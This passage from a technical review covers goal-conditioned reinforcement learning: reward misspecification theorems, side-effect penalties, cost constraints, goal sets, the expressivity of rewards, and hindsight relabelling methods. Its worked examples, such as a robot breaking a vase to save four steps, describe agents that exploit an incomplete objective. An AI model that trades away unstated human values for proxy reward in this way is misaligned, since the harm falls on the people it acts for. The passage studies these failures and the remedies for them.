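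Part of the argument applies again when rewards are discounted. The agent then maximises γᵀ, where T is the time of arrival. Every step it saves increases this value, so speed acts as a mentioned attribute. Let x be how much care the agent takes of something unmentioned, and T(x) the length of the resulting trip. If more care always takes longer, γ^T(x) falls as x rises, so the agent can always gain by being a little less careful.

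In the block example, with γ = 0.99, the 24-step route around the vase is worth 0.786 and the 20-step route through it is worth 0.818, so the robot breaks the vase to save four steps. It would do the same to save one step. Raising γ to 0.9999 shrinks the difference to 0.0004, but the route through the vase is still worth more. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.04 for breaking the vase would make the longer route worth more, but only a designer who has thought of the vase will add one. The reward is also no longer a pure indicator once the penalty is added.

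This pressure is weaker than the one in the theorem because it affects only attributes that the agent can trade for time. The damage stops when the route can't get any shorter, even if the attribute hasn't reached its lowest value. But the agent's value also includes the probability of success, so it will give up any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a slightly better chance of arriving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the agent hold all unmentioned attributes constant, which they admit is hard when nobody has a list of them. The second is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current situation. Goal-conditioned agents suit the second remedy well, because a new goal needs no retraining. But its guarantee holds only if changes between updates are small and the agent is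 "efficient", meaning that it never reduces an unmentioned attribute without gaining something in return. A goal indicator doesn't make an agent efficient, because it gives two equally long routes the same value even if one is needlessly destructive.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how detailed a designer's description of the desired outcome must be to avoid these problems. In their model, the designer's true reward depends only on outcomes, and she fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

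They define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that ignore the designer's wishes. The first also ignores its environment, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function, which would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that the second outcome is much worse, and count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two.

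The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v).

Here v is slightly above the value an agent achieves on average by maximising a random reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. A small p raises the requirement because the designer must supply a long list of safe outcomes in case the agent can't reach the first ones.

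With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is small. Marklund and colleagues get far larger numbers because they treat an outcome as the entire future that the agent will observe. In their example of a coding agent, one outcome takes terabytes to describe, and the list has to contain millions or billions of them. Their conclusion depends on defining outcomes this way and on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

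A goal carries little information by this standard. Choosing one state out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits, and a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, holds at most 80,000 bits. If the premises held with the modest numbers above, neither would be enough to keep the agent's average result from falling below the threshold.

A goal indicator satisfies some of the premises. It scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reaches them, provided that the outcome includes the arrival time if the agent discounts. It also ranks outcomes as required by the model, which allows ties. Other premises fit less well. The theorem assumes that the designer chooses the proxy knowing only her own preferences and nothing else about the environment. But a designer who puts the block on the mark and photographs it knows that this state is possible in this house, so she doesn't need a long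 list of alternatives, at least for the block's final position.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reward gives the agent no information about the others. An extension allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but according to the paper, the requirement remains large. Finally, the theorem assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. That seems doubtful for a house, where people mostly want arrangements close to what they already have.

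The rule for breaking ties matters more for goals than for ordinary rewards. When several policies have the same proxy reward, the agent in the model chooses between their outcomes using a list that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the designer's wishes, and the proof uses this rule. Exact ties may be rare with an ordinary reward, but with an undiscounted goal indicator, all policies that are sure to reach the goal tie, so the rule determines everything else that happens in the house. If the block is on the mark in both cases, the list could just as easily rank a burnt-down house above an intact one.

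Real agents break ties in other ways, such as by favouring the behaviour they learned first. A designer could also add a rule about actions, such as choosing the policy that moves the fewest things, and the theorem wouldn't cover it. Discounting breaks most ties by favouring policies that reach the goal sooner, but speed is again a property of the outcome and is unrelated to what the owner cares about.

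Marklund and colleagues see at least two ways to reduce the risk. The designer could keep updating the proxy as the agent acts, which their model doesn't cover, or she could limit the agent's capability. For the second approach, they prove that for any budget of information, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a degree of optimisation at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the real environment. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping the trained policy close to a starting policy or by stopping training early, and both methods work for goal-conditioned agents too. But the proof doesn't establish which degree of optimisation is right, and a weaker agent does less useful work. Stating a goal doesn't by itself limit optimisation, because an agent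 with a 98% chance of success still gains by reaching 99%, whatever that requires.

### A comparison that nobody in this literature makes

None of these papers directly tests whether goals reduce the harm from a bad specification, in robots or language-model agents. A direct test would train a goal-conditioned agent and a reward-maximising agent in the same environment, with the same network and the same omission from the specification, and score both on the true reward. It would also need to vary network size, since a comparison between weak agents could miss the harm.

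The navigation experiment comes closest, but Yadav and colleagues gave both agents a goal photograph and changed only the reward. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) remark in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that goal-conditioned learning doesn't by itself remove the problem of specifying rewards, because it often still needs a reward or a distance to measure progress. Their method learns that measure from the agent's experience, and they compare the method with others for reaching goals.

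It can be hard to decide what counts as the same omission in a goal and in a reward. If a reward leaves out the vase, the designer can match it with a goal that specifies only the block's position. A reward for a COVID policy that has no term for political cost is harder to match, because the reward adds up what happens every day, while a goal state describes a single moment. The fairest tests would probably use tasks that end in a definite state, such as moving a block, but goals also have the best chance of doing well on those tasks.

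## What a goal state leaves out, and what it says by accident

A goal that names only the block's position lets the robot break the vase to save four steps. A designer who wants to keep the vase can make the whole final state the goal, with the block on the mark, the vase upright and everything else in its place. The robot can never reach that state once it has broken the vase. With γ = 0.99, the short route then has a value of 0 and the route around the vase has a value of 0.786.

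Even a complete final state leaves out some harm. The robot can block the doorway while the owner is trying to leave, as long as it has moved by the end. It can gouge the side of the door frame, which the ceiling camera can't see. Or it can leave the front door open, and the wind knocks over the vase a minute after the episode ends.

### Penalties for closing off options

Some researchers have looked for a general penalty on side effects, so that nobody has to list them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

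r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b).

Here b is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, d measures how far s′ deviates from it, and β is a weight. They build d from the reachability of one state from another,

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. This is the arriving value of the goal y under the best policy, so an agent that has learned to reach arbitrary goals can already estimate it.

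The simplest deviation measure is 1 − R(s′; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. It also fails on the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent can't restore the starting arrangement whichever way it pushes the box, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the corner. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states:

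d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0).

In the house, let γ_r = 1, so that R is 1 for a state the robot can reach and 0 for one it can't, and suppose the vase is intact in half of all states. If the robot receives a penalty once for each change, the penalty is β/2 for breaking the vase and zero for going around it. The short route adds only 0.032 in task reward, so any β above 0.08 protects the vase.

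The measure doesn't account for what the owner values, though. A chip in the paint gets the same β/2 penalty as a broken vase if it is also a yes-or-no feature of the state that the robot can't reverse. Breaking a second vase adds only β/4, because breaking the first already made half of the states unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues use small grid worlds to show that the choice of baseline can create its own problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because it can't get back to the starting state once the diner has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing all episode, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would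 have broken if the agent had done nothing. They call this offsetting, and avoid it by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. To account for delayed damage, the agent then also has to simulate what follows from each of the two states.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because the owner may want something else done afterwards. They add a reward for being able to do it:

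r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. Breaking a vase lowers the sum because it makes every goal state with an intact vase unreachable.

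This reward also encourages the agent to interfere, since it can do more future tasks if nobody eats the sushi. To prevent that, the researchers replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b), where b is the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have led to. The agent then gets no credit for keeping a future task possible if the default policy would have made it impossible. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere.

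In grid-world tests, an agent with no extra reward broke the vase and pushed the box into the corner in every episode. A reward for being able to return to the start saved the vase but not the box, while the future-task reward saved both. The agent took the sushi every time without the default policy and never with it. These results used exact values for every goal. When a small goal-conditioned network estimated the values instead, the agent averaged 0.12 broken vases and 0.22 cornered boxes per episode. In the hardest puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, the network-based agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

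The 2018 and 2020 papers disagree about the baseline. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The last-action baseline penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not it then closes the door, and after that treats the broken vase as the default. So the 2020 paper returns to comparing the outcome with a whole episode of inaction, which the 2018 paper had rejected because of offsetting. But closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own action, and the owner wants only the first. It is hard to see how a baseline could separate the two without some knowledge of what she wants.

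The designer therefore no longer lists side effects, but she has to supply a default policy, a distribution of future tasks and a weight, β. A default policy of doing nothing is easy to define in a grid world but much harder to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying something. A uniform distribution over future tasks treats the vase and the paint alike, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a better one from human feedback. They tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the largest one that still let the agent finish its task. A goal-conditioned agent would need a β that works for every goal it might receive, and their experiments don't test whether one value can do this.

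### Limits on cost

A designer who knows what she wants to avoid can state it as a constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its return J_r(π) while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve this:

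min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)].

The multiplier λ is the weight placed on cost. Roughly, training raises it while the policy's cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below it. Suppose breaking the vase has a cost of 1, without discounting. Apart from the constant λd, which applies to both routes, the short route is then worth 0.818 − λ and the way round 0.786, so the robot goes round once λ exceeds 0.032. The designer doesn't have to guess this number, as she would with a penalty in the reward, but she does have to choose the limit carefully. With d = 0.1, the best policy takes the short route on one trip in ten.

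Researchers have combined such constraints with goals. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), the agent must get within a distance ε of a goal state in as few steps as possible without violating task-specific constraints. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them, and limits the total cost of an episode. The combination suits goal-conditioned agents because a broken vase is equally bad wherever the block has to go, so one cost function can serve every goal.

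The designer again has to list what the agent should avoid. A more general constraint can easily be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable. It could not make an omelette, even if its owner wanted one, because breaking an egg cannot be undone.

### Goals that fix too much

The photograph that protects the vase also specifies everything else in view. Perhaps the designer took it at noon, with the lamp off, a chair by the window and the robot's arm folded. If success requires an exact match and the robot can't switch off the lamp, every policy is worth 0 and the robot has no reason to move the block. If it can reach the switch, it will spend steps matching the lamp, the chair and its own arm to the photograph. Replacing the exact match with a measure of distance from the photograph doesn't remove the problem. If that distance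 is measured in raw pixels, a slightly brighter lamp can add more to it than having the block in the wrong room.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the user mark which parts of a goal count. They work with states that are vectors of D numbers, not with images. Along with a reference state g, the user gives a query q, a string of D zeros and ones, in which 1 means that the coordinate matters. The agent's distance from the goal is

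d_q(s, g) = (1/k) · Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)²,

where k is the number of ones in q, and the agent succeeds when this is at most a tolerance ε_q. The goal is now a set of states. Let a state of the house be (block x, block y, arm angle, lamp), with g = (5, 2, 0, 0), and let the robot be in (5, 2, 1, 1). With q = (1, 1, 1, 1) the distance is 0.5, and with q = (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 0, so the robot has finished.

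The change to training is small. Hindsight relabelling takes a past trajectory and treats a state it reached as if that had been the goal. Normally the whole state becomes the goal, arm angle and all. But a trajectory that put the block at (5, 2) also shows how to reach every goal set containing that final state, including "block at (5, 2), arm anywhere". So for each training example, Vélez García and colleagues

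1. pick a reference state g, often one from later in the same trajectory;
2. draw a random query q;
3. overwrite the coordinates that q marks as irrelevant, in the copies of s and g that describe the goal to the network, and add q itself to the input;
4. decide with d_q whether the example counts as a success, and update the agent as usual.

The agent still sees the full current state when it chooses an action, so it doesn't lose track of its own arm.

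They tested this on simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, where the agent learns only from recorded trajectories. In the simplest manipulation task, the state has 28 numbers, three of which give the position of the cube the arm has to move. The table compares three ways of relabelling, with results averaged over five learning algorithms. "Fixed coordinates" means the researchers chose the relevant coordinates before training, so the agent can't switch to others later.

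| Success rate (%) | Whole state | Queries | Fixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five manipulation tasks | 24.5 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Two mazes with a moving point | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Maze with a four-legged ant | 55.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 |

Queries more than doubled the success rate in manipulation, where most of the state is irrelevant to the task, but made no difference for the moving point, where nearly all of it is relevant. Fixed coordinates helped the ant a great deal, so including its joint angles in the goal does hurt performance. Queries didn't produce the same improvement. With them, the ant's success rate fell from 82% to 54% under one algorithm and from 61% to 30% under another. Vélez García and colleagues warn that training on many queries at once may cause interference between them.

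They also tested a single trained network on several kinds of goal, changing only the query. Success was higher than with whole-state goals for placing the cube in mid-air (99% versus 65%) and for moving the gripper to a position (98% versus 78%). It was lower for the cube's position and orientation together (29% versus 52%), although the network reached 100% on position goals and 57% on orientation goals. So a user can write a combined goal by adding a few ones to the query, but the policy may be much worse at it than at either part alone. A trial counted as a success if the state matched the goal at any moment, so these tests don't show that the agent could stay in the goal state.

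A query also brings back the vase problem. With q = (1, 1, 0, 0), the lamp no longer matters, and neither would the vase if it were a fifth coordinate. A whole-state goal includes everything by default, but a query for the block includes only the block, so the designer has to remember to add anything else that matters. It is more cautious to start from all ones and switch off only the coordinates that get in the way. If she forgets to switch one off, the robot wastes time or fails, which she will notice, but if she forgets to include the vase, the robot may break it before she finds out. Neither approach works yet with photographs, because a single pixel doesn't stand for the lamp or the vase, and Vélez García and colleagues leave images to future work.

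### Tasks that no goal state expresses

Some tasks aren't about reaching a state. The next table compares a single goal state with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state).

| Task | Goal state | Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Put the block on the mark | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the room between 19 and 21 °C | No | Yes, 1 for each step in the range |
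| Save electricity, but not at any cost in time | No | Yes, with a weight on each |
| Never ring the doorbell | No, as ringing leaves no trace | Only roughly, with a large penalty |
| Sound a different chime in each room | No | No, unless the state records the first chime |
| Break the vase on at most one trip in ten | No | Not in general |

A goal set can express the temperature range if the agent has to stay in the set, but it is then the same as the reward in that row. In general, Markov rewards can express every goal and much else, because a goal indicator is itself a Markov reward. A goal also can't rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid world with a goal square and a fire, where the task "reach the goal" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never moves. In the house, the block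 is worth 0 both at its starting point and at the bottom of the ledge.

Rewards have limits too, as the last three rows show, and these limits are the main subject of the paper by Abel and colleagues. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, each with one fixed action per state. A reward function expresses the task in a given environment if, from the starting state, all acceptable policies have the same return and all others have a lower one. They show in Theorem 4.1 that for some environments and tasks, no Markov reward function does this. The theorem also covers two other kinds of task, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

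The chimes show why. The robot passes through the west room and then the east room, and in each it sounds a high or a low chime. The owner accepts high–low and low–high but not two chimes the same, and the state records only which room the robot is in. Let the rewards be w_H and w_L in the west room and e_H and e_L in the east, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies must both have the highest return V:

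w_H + e_L = V and w_L + e_H = V.

Adding the equations and regrouping the terms gives

(w_H + e_H) + (w_L + e_L) = 2V.

The values of the two unacceptable policies therefore average V, so they can't both be below it. (Abel and colleagues use the same structure with two states and two unnamed actions.) If the state also recorded the first chime, the designer could reward the second one for being different, or write a goal set that requires the difference.

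Some environments have no such task. In a world with one state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if it held for "any finite" environment, which is incorrect. Inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare, though. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and nearly every condition they tried produced some inexpressible tasks. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists.

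### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for some Markov reward to represent them in any environment. The preferences are over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The discount may vary from step to step. Under their assumptions, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

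- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, even if only to say she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by some γ(t) from 0 to 1.

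The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth is new in this form, and in terms of a utility u it says that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

The owner's preferences about the chimes violate it. She prefers a low chime after a high one and a high chime after a low one, so the first chime changes which one she prefers next, not just how strongly. No γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reproduce her preferences after both first chimes.

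Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constraints can violate independence and continuity, and a constraint on breaking the vase can do the same. Suppose the owner tolerates a broken vase on at most 10% of trips and otherwise wants the block delivered quickly. She prefers always going round to always taking the short route. But if each option is given only a 10% chance, with a 90% chance of going round, she prefers the mixture that includes the short route, because it is faster on average and within her limit. Her preference has reversed, which independence forbids. If she tolerates no risk of breakage, continuity fails instead. She ranks a slow, safe trip between a fast, safe one and a broken vase, but no mixture of the fast trip and the broken vase is exactly as good as the slow trip, because she rejects any chance of breakage.

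In a particular house this may not matter. In the example, any penalty above 0.04 makes the robot go round the vase, just as an absolute ban would. Since delivery is worth at most 1, a penalty above 1 stops the robot in any house from taking a route that is certain to break the vase. But no finite penalty matches a ban in every house, because a shortcut may be so unlikely to break the vase that the time saved outweighs the expected penalty.

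Goal indicators are Markov rewards, so they satisfy all five axioms and can't represent these preferences either. Abel and Ho list several other ways of stating tasks in a table, and treat each as a language whose expressions stand for preferences over policies. They rate both constraints and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards. Temporal logic can state conditions on the order of events. They give a goal stated as a logical condition on states the same rating as a Markov reward, which seems generous because a bare condition has no weights for trading one aim against another.

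They also point out that such a language should offer more than expressivity. Markov rewards are easy to compute with, because an agent can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. They rate lexicographic goals, which put one aim strictly before another, as more expressive, but these goals don't support this kind of computation. Goal indicators do support it, and they let the user change the task without retraining.

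All of these results concern what a designer could write, not what she would think to write. Her photograph of the goal state includes the vase and the lamp whether or not she remembers them.

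## Training a policy that takes the goal as an input

A photograph shows the robot where the block should end up, but not how to get it there. The robot has to learn that by trial and error, which is slow with a goal indicator because every attempt that misses the goal gets a reward of 0. Suppose the robot picks one of four directions at random at each step, and only one sequence of 20 moves gets the block to the goal. It will find that sequence about once in 4²⁰ attempts, which is about a trillion.

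*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a puzzle. The state is a row of zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the agent loses a point at every step until the row matches a target. A standard value-learning algorithm solved the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so even a bonus for visiting new ones wouldn't help much. With hindsight relabelling, the same algorithm solved the puzzle for rows of up to 50 bits.

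### One failed trajectory, relabelled

Let the goal g be the block's position on the mark. The robot slides the block north along the wall and through the door, and the episode ends after 12 steps with the block just inside the east room. Call the states s₀ to s₁₂. Hindsight relabelling then works as follows:

1. The algorithm stores the attempt as it happened, as 12 transitions. Each contains a state, the action, the next state, the goal g and the reward, which is 0 every time.
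2. It picks a state that the robot did reach, most simply the last one, and takes the block's position in s₁₂ as a new goal g′.
3. It stores a second copy of the 12 transitions with g′ in place of g and recomputes the rewards. The first 11 are still 0, but the last is now 1.
4. It updates the networks on a random sample from everything stored so far, including both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses, but not what those actions do to the block. But the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen.

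With γ = 0.99, training first assigns the last action, taken in s₁₁, a value of 0.99 for the goal g′. Later updates pass this value back along the trajectory, discounting it at each step, until the first slide north has a value of 0.99¹², or 0.886. The robot has now learned a way through the door, although its data contain no success for the mark. This can still help with the mark, because a single network covers all goals and may generalise to nearby ones. The robot can also get the block through the door more often and explore from there. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since the relabelled goals get harder as the agent improves.

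Relabelling ignores anything the goal leaves out. If the block knocks over the vase on its way, the second copy still gets a reward of 1, because g′ is only a block position. If goals are whole states, g′ includes the broken vase, and the robot learns how to reach a room with a broken vase in it, which does no harm unless someone gives it such a room as a goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Fetch robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling, but learned all three almost perfectly with it. Relabelling each transition with four or eight states from later in the same episode worked much better than using goals drawn from the whole of training. Relabelling also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal, although the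 arm learned faster if it trained on many.

They then replaced the indicator with rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push lowers the reward. Durugkar and colleagues found that using the negative distance as a reward did help their simulated Fetch arm, so the failure may depend on the details of training.

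The researchers also moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two trials out of five. After they retrained it in simulation with small random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Two ways to get a policy from relabelled data

Andrychowicz and colleagues improve the policy against a learned value. One network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a, g), and a second, the actor, is the policy π(s, g), which here outputs a single action. In the notation of the earlier sections, the critic minimises

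L_Q = E[(Q(s, a, g) − y)²], where y = γ · [r + (1 − r) · Q(s′, π(s′, g), g)].

The reward r is 1 if s′ reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The target y is therefore γ on arrival, and γ times the estimated value of the next state before that. The actor minimises

L_π = −E[Q(s, π(s, g), g)],

which shifts its actions towards those the critic rates more highly. (Andrychowicz and colleagues use a reward of −1 per step until the goal, but the updates have the same form.)

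The other way is to imitate. Since the 12 actions did bring the block to s₁₂, an algorithm can treat them as a demonstration of how to get there. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL, minimises

L = −E[log π(a_t | s_t, g′)],

where g′ is a state from later in the same trajectory. The agent acts with the resulting policy, relabels the new trajectories and imitates again. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), which proposed the method, points out that it needs no reward, no expert and no value function, and reports that it often outperformed more complex algorithms. Its exploration is limited, because it comes mainly from the randomness of the policy.

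GCSL learns by imitation, so if the robot wandered around the west room for 30 steps before it found the door, GCSL copies the wandering too. A critic can compare actions, and it can combine pieces of different trajectories to learn that the door is ten steps away.

### When luck passes for skill

Imitation has a worse problem when outcomes are random. Suppose the block is one push away from the mark, with the ledge just beyond. A gentle push lands it on the mark 40% of the time and otherwise stops short. A hard push lands it on the mark 30% of the time and otherwise sends it over the ledge. The robot practises two goals equally often, "on the mark" and "below the ledge". It already has the best policy for both, pushing gently for "on the mark" and hard for "below the ledge".

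Suppose the robot now relabels its attempts and imitates them. Of 1,000 gentle pushes, 400 end on the mark. Of 1,000 hard pushes, all aimed at the lower floor, 300 end on the mark, and relabelling turns them into demonstrations of how to reach it. The other 700 hard pushes become demonstrations of how to reach the lower floor, so they don't count against the hard push when the goal is the mark. Gentle pushes therefore make up 400 of the 700 demonstrations for the mark. The imitating policy pushes gently 57% of the time when given that goal, and its success rate drops from 40% to 35.7%. If the robot repeats the process, the probability of a gentle push falls to 35%, then 22%, then 14%, and approaches zero.

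Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain this with a formula. If β(a | s) is the mixture of everything the agent did in state s, whatever its goal was at the time, perfect imitation gives

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · β(a | s),

where Q is the discounted probability of reaching g under that mixture. Imitation thus takes two steps. It averages the policies for all goals, which can make them worse, and then shifts the average towards actions that more often reached g, which makes it better. In the example, the first step does more damage than the second repairs. More data or a larger network can't fix this, since the formula already assumes perfect learning.

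The averaging does little harm if different goals take the agent through different states. It does most harm when the goals need different actions in the same state, which is more likely with a wide range of goals and random outcomes. It can do harm even without random outcomes, because an action that reaches the goal by a detour also keeps some of its probability.

Eysenbach and colleagues propose to cancel the averaging. The agent also learns the average policy π_N(a | s), and chooses its next policy in proportion to

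[π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)] · β(a | s, g),

where β(a | s, g) is its previous policy for the same goal. The ratio in brackets is 4 to 3 in favour of the gentle push, so a robot that already pushes gently keeps doing so, and one that starts undecided gets there over several rounds. (Their proof of convergence also requires the agent to discard some of the relabelled data, but they found this unnecessary in practice.) On the simulated tasks from the original GCSL paper, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. When they skewed the actions or the goals in those tasks, it improved the median by 149% and 62%. They suspect that the original tasks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

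A critic trained on relabelled data can make a similar mistake. In the first round above, the data for the mark contain 300 hard pushes, all successful, because every hard push that missed the mark was aimed at the lower floor. Ignoring the discount, the critic learns that a hard push always works. Once the robot tries hard pushes for the mark, the failures stored under that goal lower the estimate. But each push that reaches the mark is still stored twice, once as it happened and once relabelled, so the estimate stays above the true 30%.

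### Learning from the goals it missed

GCSL throws away the fact that the robot was aiming for the mark and missed. Zhang and colleagues use that information in a method called GCSL-NF, for "negative feedback". Their network p(g | s, a) estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to g, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. One part of the loss imitates the relabelled trajectory by pushing the estimate for the action taken towards 1, with a weaker push towards 0 for all actions. The other part looks at the original goal:

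L_o = E[γ^(T−t) · H(p(g | s_t, a_t), sim(s_T, g))].

Here H is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two probabilities, and T is the last step. The function sim estimates how close the final state came to the goal. It is also a network, and it learns from the agent's own trajectories to recognize which pairs of states are a few steps apart, so nobody has to supply a distance measure.

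In the failed attempt with the block, sim(s₁₂, g) might be 0.05. With the mark as the goal, training then lowers the estimates for all 12 actions towards 0.05, including the slides north, which were correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback doesn't identify what caused a failure. It does discourage the agent from repeating a failed attempt.

They compared the method with others in simulation. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs; lower is better. "Critic" is a value-based method with relabelling. "Contrastive" is the method from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states in other trajectories.

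| Task | GCSL | Critic | Contrastive | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Plane with an obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
| Four rooms | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.668 | 0.495 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.078 |
| Fetch arm, reaching | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Fetch arm, pushing | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.060 | 0.049 |

GCSL-NF did best in tasks where the agent had to get around an obstacle or move an object, but not in the two easiest tasks. The comparison has weaknesses. In the first four tasks, the critic learned from straight-line distance, which is misleading around walls. It also failed at pushing with the Fetch arm, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved a very similar task with the same kind of algorithm, so its settings or training time may explain the failure. In the four rooms, even GCSL-NF finished about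 half a unit from the goal on average, on a map 2.4 units wide.

Another test shows the effect of the feedback more directly. Before training, the researchers gave each agent a strong bias toward moving right. GCSL never lost this bias, because it treated each trip to the right as a successful demonstration of how to reach somewhere on the right. GCSL-NF and the contrastive method both recovered almost completely.

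Negative feedback can also teach an agent a rule that isn't part of the goal. Zhang and colleagues marked a danger zone on the open plane and set the target to 0, for every goal, whenever an action would enter it. The trained agent mostly went around the zone's core, even after they switched off all safeguards. In a second test, the agent had to pass through a particular corner on its way to the goal, a requirement that no goal state can express. They excluded trajectories that broke this rule from the imitation data and treated them as failures, and the agent learned the rule more reliably than agents trained with a penalty in the reward. A designer who has thought of the vase could protect it in the same way.

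### Exploration and scale without rewards

Relabelling explains how an agent learns from the states it reaches, but not how it comes to reach new ones. One obvious way to help it do so is to let it practise on goals of increasing difficulty. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave a contrastive agent the same hard goal in every episode, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. In a simulated manipulation task, the arm learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the right place. The researchers say they lack a clear theoretical explanation for this. The result doesn't contradict the benefit of relabelling, because the agent pursues only one goal but still trains on the many states it happens to reach.

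Larger networks also help. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks without rewards or demonstrations. Most reinforcement learning work uses networks with two to five layers, while theirs had up to 1,024. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and deeper networks learned qualitatively different behaviours.

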